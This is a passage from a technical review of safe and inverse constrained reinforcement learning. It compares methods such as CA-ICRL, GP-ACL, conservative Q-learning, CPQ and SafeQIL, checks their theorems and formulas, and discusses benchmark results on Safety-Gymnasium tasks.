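CA-ICRL also lets users check whether they have enough demonstrations. The user sets a target reward for the policy. If the policy falls short, the user collects more demonstrations, which loosens the constraint, and tries again. In Walker at 80% confidence, violations fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations. Increasing the number to 20,000 added little.

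This test works only if the target reward is achievable. The best permitted route in the lion cartoon earns 9, so if a user sets the target at 10, the test will always indicate that more demonstrations are needed. It can't distinguish too little data from a rule that lowers the achievable reward.

### Does the uncertainty grow with the coverage gap?

None of these three methods was published with a measurement of whether its uncertainty grows with distance from the demonstrations. The VICRL paper plots sampled constraints next to a histogram of the states visited in testing, but doesn't quantify the relationship between them. Xu and Liu's evidence on ignorance consists mainly of the grid-world maps and comparisons with versions of the method that lack one component.

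Subramanian and colleagues come closest to measuring uncertainty about unseen states, with a test of *calibration*. If a method is well calibrated, about 80% of the trajectories it gives a feasibility of 0.8 are allowed. On 500 simulated trajectories, half of them allowed, CA-ICRL was better calibrated than VICRL in four of five tasks and similar in Pendulum. But the test pools all the trajectories, so a method could do well on average while being badly overconfident about the few that are far from any demonstration. In a simulator, where the true constraint is known, it would be easy to group the trajectories by distance from the demonstrations and check calibration in each group.

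With a *Gaussian process*, the uncertainty grows with distance by construction. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which gives a mean and a variance for the unknown constraint at every state. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, use one with the variance

$$\mathrm{var}(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\big(k(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}k(X,x)$$

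Here $X$ is the set of data points, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data, and $k$ measures how closely the values at two states should agree. A common choice for $k$ is $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the states and $\ell$ is a *length scale*. With a single noiseless data point, the variance at distance $d$ is $1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$. It is zero at the point itself, 22% of its maximum at half a length scale, 63% at one and 98% at two.

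The length scale determines how quickly uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The algorithm fits the length scale to that data, so it doesn't account for a lamppost that no demonstration had to go around. The Lipschitz constant of a barrier function has the same limitation.

The variance here depends on distance from the data points, which are only the states where a demonstration presses against the constraint boundary. Qiu and colleagues identify these states from the KKT conditions. A state in the middle of an open area can therefore have a high variance even though the expert passed through it, so this distance is not quite the same as the coverage gap.

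### Exploring to find out

A learner can also reduce its uncertainty by exploring. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* analyses a learner that starts without knowing how the environment responds to its actions. In every state it visits, it records what happens when it acts and observes which action the expert would take. This requires an expert who can be consulted in any state the learner reaches, so a fixed set of recordings isn't enough.

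After $N$ visits to a state-action pair, the error in its estimated cost is, with high probability, at most

$$\min\Big(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{\ell}{2N}},\; C_{\max}\Big)$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is a constant that depends on the task, $\ell$ is a factor that grows only logarithmically with $N$, and $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost. Halving the error takes about four times as many visits. Every unvisited pair gets the maximum, regardless of its distance from a demonstration.

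The paper's BEAR algorithm uses this bound as a reward, so the learner explores the states where uncertainty is highest. PCSE refines this by considering only policies that might still be optimal, which avoids visits to states that only worse policies would reach. PCSE needed the fewest samples of the six exploration strategies tested in four grid worlds, although all six ended up performing similarly.

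The number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy is enormous. For BEAR it grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Take 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards and costs of at most 1, and an error of 0.1. If the smallest advantage that one action has over another is also 0.1, $\sigma$ is about 3,500 and the expression comes to roughly 50 trillion, before constants and logarithms.

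Even with unlimited exploration, we couldn't determine for every state whether it is allowed or forbidden, because the bound measures the distance to the minimal constraint set. That set allows the upstream bridge even if the expert turns back from it every time, since crossing would not have earned more reward. For this reason, the overlap between learned and true constraints levelled off below a perfect match in two of the four grid worlds.

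Exploration can also be dangerous, because the states that the learner knows least about may be forbidden. In a simulator a violation does no harm, but a simulator can reveal only the dangers it includes. On a real robot, BEAR would send the robot into states because the learner is uncertain about them. PCSE limits the estimated cost of its exploring policies, but the limit includes an allowance of four times the current error. With a discount factor of 0.9 and costs of at most 1, the allowance starts at 40, while no policy can have a total cost above 10. The limit therefore excludes no policies until the error has fallen to about a quarter of its starting value. Even then, it relies on estimated costs, which can be low for a danger that the learner has not yet discovered.

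### Asking for informative demonstrations

Qiu and colleagues leave the travelling to the expert. Their algorithm, GP-ACL, chooses a start and a goal, and the expert demonstrates a safe path between them. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to the states where the demonstrations so far touch the boundary.
2. Draw several plausible constraint functions from it, and on the boundary of each one find the state with the highest variance.
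3. Place a start and a goal on either side of that state, so that the shortest safe path would have to press against the boundary there.
4. Add the expert's new demonstrations to the data.

Step 3 depends on the shape of the obstacle. If it bulges outwards, the start and goal should lie to the left and right of the bulge, but if it curves inwards, they should lie along the line into the dent. Since the shape is unknown, the learner requests both placements.

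The comparison was with a version that picks starts and goals at random. The table gives the share of test points that each version misclassified as safe or unsafe:

| System | Random requests | GP-ACL |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, obstacle 1 | 2.1% | 0.04% |
| Wheeled robot, obstacle 2 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Wheeled robot, obstacle 3 | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| Point robot in three dimensions | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Quadcopter | 5.8% | 0.8% |

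Most of the improvement was near the edges of the obstacles, where the random version made most of its mistakes. GP-ACL also did better with a seven-jointed robot arm, both in simulation and on real hardware, but Qiu and colleagues report no accuracy for the arm because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample. The results are good evidence that the variance shows where a demonstration would help. They also depend on a cooperative expert whose aim the learner knows, which here is a short, smooth path.

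Some risk remains, because someone has to begin at the requested start. GP-ACL generally requires the start and goal to be at least 55% likely to be safe, but for some starting points the threshold is 30%. Far from the data, the Gaussian process's mean returns to zero, the value at the boundary, so a completely unknown state counts as 50% likely to be safe, which meets the lower threshold. A human expert could refuse a dangerous request, but a robot that sets itself up at the requested start would need another safeguard.

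### Avoiding what remains unknown

When nobody can explore or ask questions, the agent has to take its own uncertainty into account when it acts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed one way to do this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), an early paper in AI safety. They start from a reward function written by a designer rather than from demonstrations. Suppose a designer builds a robot to find gold in a landscape of grass and dirt paths, and writes a reward that works well there. The robot is then sent somewhere with lava, which the designer never considered. The written reward has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally may walk into it.

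Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward $\tilde r$ as evidence about the true reward $r$. They assume that the designer tends to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind:

$$P(\tilde r\mid r) \propto e^{\,k\,J_r(\pi_{\tilde r})}$$

Here $\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that the written reward produces in that environment, $J_r$ is its return under the true reward, and $k$ measures the designer's skill. That environment had no lava, so the true value of lava doesn't affect this probability, and the update leaves the robot's uncertainty about lava unchanged.

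A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose crossing the lava is worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, the rest of that route earns 10, and the way round earns 8. The lava route is worth 10 on average, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. A *risk-averse* planner compares the worst cases, 0 for the lava route and 8 for the way round, and goes round. In the paper's simulations, risk-averse planners entered lava much less often than planners that followed the written reward.

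The same rule would keep the robot off a harmless meadow if the designer's landscape had no meadows. The rule also works only if some feature distinguishes the new terrain from familiar terrain. If the robot's sensors record only colour, and the lava is the same brown as the dirt paths, the planner has no uncertainty about the lava and so no reason to avoid it.

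## Limiting the value of unseen states

A risk-averse planner like the one that avoids lava needs a probability distribution over the value of unknown terrain. A simpler way to get similar caution is to keep the estimated value of unfamiliar behaviour low during training, without calculating how uncertain each estimate is.

### Why a maximising agent finds overestimates

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose ten actions are each worth 5, and the errors in the estimates average zero with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 8.1 on average, which is about 3 too high. The Bellman update passes part of this error back to all the states that lead to this one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the state one step earlier gets a value of 7.3 instead of 4.5.

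In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent trains on a fixed set of recordings, so it can't try the overrated action and correct the estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the Bellman update uses the values of actions the new policy would choose, but the network has learned only from actions in the recordings. The policy therefore tends to choose unrecorded actions whose estimated values are too high.

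The effect can be severe. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error, scored −4.3 when trained offline on recordings of a mediocre HalfCheetah policy, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Copying the recorded actions scored 36.1.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues' answer, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

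$$\min_Q\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of recordings, $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $y$ is the Bellman target (the reward plus the discounted value of the next step), and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term pushes down the values of actions the policy would take, and the second pushes up the values of actions in the recordings. As in Anwar and colleagues' feasibility classifier, the two terms cancel where the policy's actions match those in the recordings.

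If each state and action has its own entry in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ is the share of the recordings that take action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the recordings go left 90% of the time and right 10%, the policy does the reverse, and $\alpha=1$. The value of going right falls by 8 and the value of going left rises by 0.9. The policy's average value falls by 7.1, and this reduction shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the recorded behaviour.

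If $\alpha$ is large enough, then with high probability that average, the policy's expected value, is no higher than its true value at every recorded state. The required $\alpha$ gets smaller as the data grow. Individual actions can still be overrated, as going left is in the example. Kumar and colleagues also prove that a large enough $\alpha$ makes CQL overestimate the difference in value between recorded actions and the actions it pushes down. In the terms used here, CQL adds a margin whose size depends on how often an action was recorded, not on any coverage gap.

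For simplicity, the main proof of the guarantee assumes that every action appears at least once at every recorded state. If an action never appears at a state, no squared-error term counteracts the penalty, so in a table the penalty would lower that action's value indefinitely. In a neural network, the weights the action shares with recorded actions limit the drop. The guarantee also covers only recorded states. Training never uses the value of any other state, but Kumar and colleagues note that the finished policy may still reach one when it runs.

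CQL did best on recordings that combined random and expert behaviour, scoring between 91 and 111 on three simulated robots, while no competing method scored above 53. It also raised the HalfCheetah score mentioned above to 44.4.

*Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* describes CQL as penalising pairs absent from the dataset, but the formula also marks down actions that are merely rare.<br>

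That matters when the best behaviour is rare. Suppose an expert always takes one action that a random policy almost never takes. The penalty for copying the expert is about $\alpha$ if half of the recordings come from the expert, and about $9\alpha$ if only a tenth do. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that, as expected, CQL's performance on two simulated robots fell as the share of random data rose. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) applies the penalty only to actions outside the data, and proves that, with a suitable weight, its estimate is higher than CQL's but still no higher than the true value.

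### Treating unrecorded actions as costly

CQL penalises actions that are rare in the recordings, whether or not they are safe. If the recordings contain many collisions, it does not penalise colliding. Offline safe methods therefore use recordings that include a cost for each step, and learn a second Q-function, $Q_c$, to estimate the total cost.

One approach is to limit both the expected cost and how far the policy may depart from the recordings. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) give this as the standard statement of the problem. But the two limits can conflict, as Xu, Zhan and Zhu argued in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). If half of the recorded drivers speed, a policy that stays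 close to the recordings speeds about half the time. Deleting the speeding drivers' data removes the conflict but also discards whatever those drivers did well.

Xu and colleagues drop the second limit and instead make unrecorded actions look unsafe. Their method, CPQ, trains the cost function with

$$\min_{Q_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-y_c\big)^2\Big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]$$

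where $y_c$ is the Bellman target for cost and $\nu$ produces unrecorded actions. To find these, CPQ samples actions from the policy and passes them through a network that has learned to compress and reconstruct the recorded ones. An action with an unusual compressed form counts as unrecorded. Training raises the average cost of such actions to 1.5 times the safety limit, whatever their true cost.

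The reward update then counts future reward as zero for any next action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. Zero is pessimistic only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. If an agent lost a point for every step before reaching its goal, zero would be the highest possible value, and the rule would favor the actions it is meant to exclude.

Xu and colleagues found that the inflated costs also spread to recorded actions near the edge of the data, and that an ordinary Lagrange multiplier worked badly with these costs. CPQ therefore uses a cut-off instead of subtracting the cost from the reward.

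The more recent *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism to both the cost and the reward value. It labels a recorded step unsafe if a high cost follows within a fixed number of steps, so steps before a collision can also be labelled unsafe. A generator trained on the recordings then produces new state-action pairs. Some are pairs that a classifier labels unsafe. To get the others, the method conditions the generator on cost levels just outside the recorded range and keeps the pairs that the generator reconstructs badly. Training raises the average cost of all these pairs above one threshold and lowers their average reward value below another.

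Tao and colleagues give a formula for the reward threshold that is supposed to rank every safe action above every unsafe one. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a hazard ten steps away, the threshold must be below about −0.11. But the proof assumes this reward is received at every later step, which adds up to about −10.6, while the training objective applies the threshold to the total. An unsafe action could therefore earn 1 for ten steps, about 9.6 after discounting, lose only 0.1 at the end, and still score higher than a safe action that earns nothing. The threshold would have to be about a hundred times lower for the proof to apply.

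*V-OCBF* (2025) learns a barrier function from recordings without evaluating unrecorded actions. Averaging over the recorded actions would make the safe set too small, because it assumes that the agent will act no better than the recorded policy. Maximising over all actions could select one that is not in the recordings. *V-OCBF* instead uses *expectile regression*, which gives an estimate between the two by weighting underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If the recorded actions lead equally often to values of 0 and 10, the average is 5. With a weight of 0.9 on underestimates and 0.1 on overestimates, the estimate $m$ satisfies $0.9(10-m)=0.1m$, so $m=9$, which is close to the best recorded value without exceeding it.

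### SafeQIL

These methods need recorded costs or safety labels, but Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm, SafeQIL, uses neither. It starts from safe demonstrations and a known reward. The learner also trains in a simulator, so the method isn't offline.

SafeQIL trains a *discriminator* $\phi(s)$, a network that estimates the probability that a state came from the demonstrations and not from the learner. As with the earlier classifiers, a state that both visit equally often should score 0.5. The logarithm of this score is the penalty for being in the state, and the score also determines how much of the task reward counts:

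$$R(s,a) = \phi(s)\,r(s,a) + \big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s)$$

| Discriminator score | Penalty | Combined reward if the task pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.97 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.55 |

A perfect discriminator would give a score of zero to every state that only the learner visits, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An extra term in the discriminator's training prevents such sudden drops by pulling the discriminator's slope towards 1 at points between demonstrated and learner states. Papadopoulos and Vouros found that the term's weight was the most critical setting, and they tuned it separately for each task.

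The penalty alone would not stop the learner from overestimating what comes after an unseen state, so SafeQIL adds a cap. For each state the learner visited, it finds a matching demonstrated state $s^*$, where the expert took action $a^*$, received reward $r^*$ and went on to take action $a'^*$ in state $s'^*$. The cap is the estimated value of what the expert did there:

$$\bar Q = r^* + \gamma\,Q(s'^*,a'^*)$$

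The Q-function then trains on a combined loss, averaged over equal numbers of steps from the learner and the expert:

$$\sum_{\text{learner}}\Big[(1-\phi)\max(Q-\bar Q,0)^2 + (1-\phi)\big(Q-\log\phi-\gamma Q'\big)^2 + \phi\,\big(Q-r-\gamma Q'\big)^2\Big] + \sum_{\text{expert}}\big(Q-r-\gamma Q'\big)^2$$

Here $Q'$ is the value of the next step. The first term applies the cap and is zero when the Q-value is below the cap. The second is a Bellman update with the penalty as the reward, and the third is an ordinary Bellman update, which in practice includes a bonus for randomness. The expert's steps always get the full task reward.

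Training repeats five steps:

1. The learner takes one step in the simulator, and the algorithm stores it.
2. The algorithm draws 256 stored steps and 256 demonstrated steps.
3. It matches each stored state to a demonstrated one and calculates the cap.
4. It updates the discriminator, and then the Q-function with the combined loss.
5. It adjusts the policy towards actions with higher Q-values.

SafeQIL keeps two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate of the next step's value, which is another common way to limit overestimation. The experiments ran for a million steps, and the store was large enough to hold all of them. Bad states from early in training therefore stay in the discriminator's data, which should prevent the "constraint forgetting" that Peng and Billard describe.

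The Q-value can exceed the cap, because the cap is only one term in the loss. If the discriminator is certain that a state is unfamiliar, the first two terms have equal weight and the third vanishes. If the penalised Bellman update then gives a value of 12 and the cap is 8, the loss is smallest halfway between them, so the Q-value settles at 10, which is 2 above the cap.

### Testing the theorem

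Papadopoulos and Vouros motivate the cap with a theorem. It assumes that membership in the demonstrations is a yes-or-no matter, that unseen states bring only penalties, and that task rewards are never negative. For any policy $\pi$ and any unseen state $s$, it then claims

$$Q^\pi(s,a) \le \min_{(s^d,a^d)} Q^{\pi_d}(s^d,a^d)$$

where $\pi_d$ is the demonstrated policy. The theorem describes the states $s^d$ as the closest demonstrated states that the agent can reach afterwards, while the notation takes the minimum over the whole support of the demonstrations.

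An example shows how the two readings differ. Suppose the penalty is −1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent can step from the unseen state straight back into a demonstrated state worth 10. The unseen state is then worth $-1+0.9\times10=8$. If the minimum in the theorem covers only the state the agent returns to, this value must be below 10, and it is. But the demonstrations may also contain a final step that earns 1 and ends the task. If the minimum covers every demonstrated step, it is then at most 1, which is less than 8, so the claim is false.

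The limit can fail even among nearby states. If the unseen state lies between the state worth 10 and the final state, one step from each, the minimum is 1 and the agent can still get 8 by going the other way.

The last line of the proof contains an error. The proof correctly shows that the immediate reward in an unseen state is no higher than the lowest demonstrated reward. But it doesn't follow that the total, after adding the value of the rest of the path, is no higher than the lowest demonstrated Q-value when the path leads back to a valuable state.

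A narrower claim does hold. An unseen state from which the agent steps back into a demonstrated state is worth no more than the demonstrated state, provided the agent does no better from the demonstrated state than the expert did. That condition may fail with human demonstrators, who may be slow or take roundabout routes. Papadopoulos and Vouros also acknowledge that the inequality is not guaranteed when membership is a probability, as it is in the algorithm. The theorem is a reason to try a cap, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the trained Q-function.

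Papadopoulos and Vouros describe the matching state as the "closest" one, but their formula selects the demonstrated state with the *minimum* cosine similarity. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ranges from 1, when they point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite ways, so the formula, read literally, picks the least similar state. The conference version has the same formula. The most likely explanation is a slip for the maximum, or for the minimum cosine *distance*. The distinction matters to anyone who implements the method from the paper, and only the released code could show which rule the experiments used.

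Even with the error corrected, cosine similarity ignores magnitude. A state with readings (1, 1) matches one with readings (10, 10) perfectly, so the cap for a robot moving slowly near its starting point could come from a state in which it was moving fast and far away. The cap therefore doesn't reflect the coverage gap in any ordinary sense of distance.

### What each part contributes

Papadopoulos and Vouros removed one part of SafeQIL at a time in a task where a simple robot must reach a series of goals without entering hazards. Each version learned from the same 40 human demonstrations, none of which had any cost. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs:

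| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.27 ± 1.85 | 34.22 ± 2.71 |
| No cap | 4.34 ± 4.41 | 29.02 ± 14.03 |
| Cap chosen without cosine similarity | 3.74 ± 2.52 | 30.25 ± 19.10 |
| Q-value must equal the cap | −10.62 ± 7.81 | 15.47 ± 8.67 |
| No penalised update for unseen states | 1.07 ± 0.91 | 44.99 ± 4.95 |
| No expert steps in the loss | −3.71 ± 1.00 | 8.41 ± 3.76 |
| No ordinary update for the learner's steps | 2.67 ± 1.78 | 15.42 ± 13.81 |

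With the cap, the cost varied less between runs, but its mean was about 5 points higher. Three runs of each version are too few to be sure that the cap reduced the variation. If costs are roughly normally distributed and the two versions were equally variable, a difference in spread this large would still appear about 7% of the time. Removing the matching rule also left the mean slightly lower and the spread much wider, and the same caution applies to that result.

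The penalty is the only part whose removal raised the mean cost, from 34 to 45, close to the 49 of an agent trained with SAC and no constraint. The other parts mostly increase the reward but make the agent less safe. Without the expert's steps in the loss, for example, the cost falls to 8, but the reward becomes negative because the agent hardly attempts the task.

Papadopoulos and Vouros also retuned the discriminator's slope term for several of the reduced versions, so some of these differences may come from the retuning rather than the missing part.

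### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

SafeQIL's discriminator estimates whether a state looks like the demonstrations, but the algorithm uses this estimate as if it measured danger. In the lion cartoon, an empty meadow gets the same penalty as the lower bridge if the learner visits both and the expert visits neither.

The case for this substitution is weaker in SafeQIL than in offline learning. An offline agent doesn't know what reward an unrecorded action brings or where it leads, so a low estimate guards against that uncertainty, whether or not the action is dangerous. SafeQIL's learner has been to the meadow and seen what happens there. It only lacks knowledge of whether the expert would object, and as with the upstream bridge, the expert's absence does little to settle that.

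The discriminator can also miss violations. It takes only states as input, so it can't directly detect a forbidden action in a familiar state. If a rule prohibits sounding the horn near a hospital, and the state doesn't record the sound, a learner that drives the expert's route while sounding the horn gets no penalty.

Papadopoulos and Vouros mainly argue that SafeQIL lets an agent recover after it leaves the demonstrated states. They do not claim that every unseen state is unsafe. Anwar and colleagues multiply feasibilities along a trajectory, whereas SafeQIL scores each step separately, so an agent that has strayed still has a reason to prefer actions that lead back. With the numbers used above, returning at once is worth 8, returning after one more unseen step is worth $-1+0.9\times8=6.2$, and staying away forever is worth −10.

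This is a good answer to the worry that pessimism leaves an agent helpless once it is off the expert's path. But it relies on the way back being safe, and it doesn't distinguish harmless unseen states, like the meadow, from dangerous ones, like the lion. The same arithmetic can also lead the agent to choose a short route through danger. Suppose the expert's detour takes five unrewarded steps to reach a state worth 10, which makes the detour worth $0.9^5\times10=5.9$ at the start. If a shortcut passes through one unseen state worth 8, entering it is worth $0.9\times8=7.2$, so the agent takes the shortcut even if that state is dangerous.

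A strict cap could prevent this if the unseen state's match is the start of the detour, because the unseen state's value then can't exceed 5.9 and entering it is worth only 5.3. But SafeQIL's loss puts the value halfway between 5.9 and 8, at about 6.95, so the shortcut is worth 6.3, which is still better than the detour. If the match is the state worth 10, the cap has no effect.

Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that the method depends on how well the demonstrations cover the task, that the discriminator may be badly calibrated far from them, and that the matching is simple. They expect these weaknesses to make the agent too cautious in some poorly covered regions and not cautious enough in others.

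Better evidence that a state is dangerous has to come from something other than its unfamiliarity. *OSIL* (2026) infers costs from trajectories labelled as non-preferred. Its policy imitates recorded behaviour while avoiding actions with a high estimated cost, and the weight on cost rises when the policy's actions have higher estimated costs than the recorded ones. A high estimated cost then indicates that an action resembles behaviour somebody rejected, but a learner with only safe demonstrations has no examples of rejected behaviour.

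## How the methods compare in safe reinforcement learning

The main methods differ in how they treat unseen states and in the information they require. In the table, "better-paid" means earning more reward than the expert.

| Method | How demonstrations become low-cost | Treatment of unseen states | Guarantee | What it needs besides demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | No demonstrated state can be forbidden | Forbidden if an unconstrained expert would often go there | Greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the best possible effect | Reward, dynamics, finitely many states |
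| ICRL and VICRL | Training raises their feasibility | Costly where only the learner goes; extrapolation elsewhere | None | Reward, online trials |
| Gaurav and colleagues | Limit on the expert's total cost | Costly where the learner departs from the expert; extrapolation elsewhere | Idealised version matches the expert's behaviour | Reward, budget, online trials |
| PUCL | Positive examples for a classifier | Costly on better-paid paths beyond a chosen distance; extrapolation elsewhere | None | Reward, online trials, distance threshold |
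| Chou and colleagues | Demonstrated states count as safe | Unsafe if every explanation of the data agrees; otherwise unsure | Correct verdicts if the assumptions about expert and obstacles hold | At least part of the reward, dynamics |
| CF-KKT | Costs at or just below zero | Costly on better-paid simulated paths; extrapolation elsewhere | Each such path breaks the constraint somewhere, in ideal conditions | Reward, recordings to train the policy |
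| Robey and colleagues | Barrier value above a margin | Limited by smoothness near the data; unsafe just beyond it | Agent can stay in the certified set | Dynamics, bounds on steepness |
| Kim and colleagues | No expert may exceed a zero budget | Costly where learners go and no expert does | Low average cost on similar new tasks | Rewards, many tasks, online trials |
| CoCoRL | Their feature totals define the safe set | Allowed if the policy's feature totals stay inside that set | Whole set is safe if costs are linear in the features | Suitable features, a simulator |
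| SafeQIL | Full task reward for the expert's steps | Penalty for unfamiliarity, soft cap on value | None for the trained agent | Reward, online trials |
| Plain IRL with a known reward | Penalty pulls their cost towards zero | Cost can grow without limit where only the learner goes | Equivalent to ICRL if costs can scale freely | Reward, online trials |
| OSIL | Imitation of recorded behaviour | Costly if similar to rejected behaviour | Bound on lost reward, none on safety | Examples of rejected behaviour |

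The only methods that guarantee anything about particular unseen states assume known dynamics, the right obstacle shapes or the right features. The published benchmarks mostly compare ICRL, VICRL, SafeQIL and imitation. These methods need little more than a reward and a simulator, but they guarantee nothing about any particular unseen state, so the only evidence for them is experimental.

### Four Safety-Gymnasium tasks

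Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SafeQIL with earlier methods on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. In PointGoal1, a simple robot visits a series of goals among hazards. In PointCircle2, it earns the most reward by circling as close as possible to boundaries it must not cross. A car-like robot presses buttons in CarButton1 and pushes an object in CarPush2.

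A person recorded 40 demonstrations of each task with a keyboard, all with zero cost. Each method was trained three times with different random seeds, and the trained policies were tested for 40 episodes. The comparison included an adversarial imitator, which was rewarded only by a discriminator's estimate of how expert-like its behaviour was, not by the task reward. It also included two standard algorithms without constraints, SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). SafeQIL and the imitator build on SAC, while ICRL and VICRL build on PPO. ICRL and PPO each ran in a short and a long configuration. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

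| Method | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34 | 27.1 / 29 | −3.8 / 70 | −0.6 / 57 |
| ICRL, short | 23.2 / 63 | 28.4 / 178 | 0.3 / 222 | 0.0 / 203 |
| ICRL, long | −0.5 / 43 | 8.2 / 34 | −15.8 / 146 | 1.2 / 179 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63 | 26.3 / 5.5 | −14.1 / 35 | −9.1 / 56 |
| Imitator | 7.2 / 45 | 11.9 / 34 | 0.1 / 98 | 0.8 / 88 |
| SAC, unconstrained | 27.5 / 49 | 58.8 / 392 | 19.5 / 299 | 1.5 / 245 |
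| PPO, unconstrained, short | 23.6 / 61 | 43.2 / 250 | 11.7 / 460 | 0.4 / 317 |
| PPO, unconstrained, long | 26.7 / 57 | 32.6 / 409 | 11.7 / 432 | 0.7 / 239 |
| Person | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than SAC in every task, by 30% in PointGoal1 and by 92% in PointCircle2. Even the smaller reduction is about seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the agent lost four-fifths of its reward in achieving that reduction, and its reward was negative in both car tasks. No learned policy matched the human on both cost and reward in any task.

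Papadopoulos and Vouros write that in PointGoal1, SafeQIL is the only method that improves on SAC's safety while keeping a positive reward. This is true of the worst-case measure in a separate analysis, which adds one standard deviation to every method's cost, but not of the averages. On average, the imitator was also safer than SAC and earned a positive reward, which was higher than SafeQIL's. It fails the worst-case measure because its cost varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 19.

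They also conclude that SafeQIL consistently reduces cost compared with ICRL and VICRL. That is right for ICRL, but VICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks. In the two car tasks, VICRL's low cost came with the worst or nearly the worst reward. In PointCircle2, however, VICRL earned almost as much reward as SafeQIL with less than a fifth of the cost.

Of the methods compared, the imitator most weakens the case for SafeQIL. It earned more reward than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks, even though it was trained without the task reward. SafeQIL's average cost was lower in all four tasks, but the difference was always less than twice its standard error. With three runs per method, the experiment can't show that SafeQIL's extra components make it safer than imitation.

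### Settings that affect the ranking

In PointGoal1, ICRL's learned constraint had very little effect. ICRL trains its policies with PPO, and its cost was 63, compared with 61 for PPO without any constraint, which earned almost the same reward. SAC, also unconstrained, had a lower cost of 49, but most of that gap comes from the difference between SAC and PPO. VICRL also stayed close to PPO in this task, while in PointCircle2 it cut PPO's cost from 409 to 5.5 and kept four-fifths of the reward. The boundary in PointCircle2 is probably easier to learn than the scattered hazards in PointGoal1.

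ICRL and VICRL may also have been at a disadvantage. Papadopoulos and Vouros tried three published configurations of ICRL and nine of VICRL, but only in PointGoal1. They then used the best ones in every task and adjusted only the regulariser's strength. The best ICRL configuration trains for only 500,000 steps, so they added a longer one, which uses VICRL's settings and trains for 3 million. SafeQIL trained for 1 million steps, and they tuned its discriminator for each task.

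More demonstrations didn't reliably lower the cost. With 40, 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations of PointGoal1, SafeQIL's cost was 34, 30, 34 and 44, and VICRL's was 63, 33, 63 and 55. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the person giving the demonstrations changed habits between recording sessions, so the learner saw different actions for very similar states. That is plausible, but with costs varying this much, a ranking of the methods at one dataset size may not hold at another.

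One criterion for choosing the best method in each task is a trade-off ratio, which divides the percentage reduction in cost by the percentage reduction in reward, both relative to SAC. An agent that stood still and had zero reward and zero cost would score $100/100 = 1$. SafeQIL scored 0.38 in PointGoal1, 0.64 in CarButton1 and 0.54 in CarPush2, so the ratio would rank the motionless agent above it in all three. The ratio also favored an agent with low reward in PointGoal1 with 160 demonstrations. ICRL's long configuration scored 0.69 with a reward of −7.1 and a cost of 6.6, while SafeQIL scored 0.52 with a reward of 11.3 and a cost of 34.

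### A benchmark with known constraints

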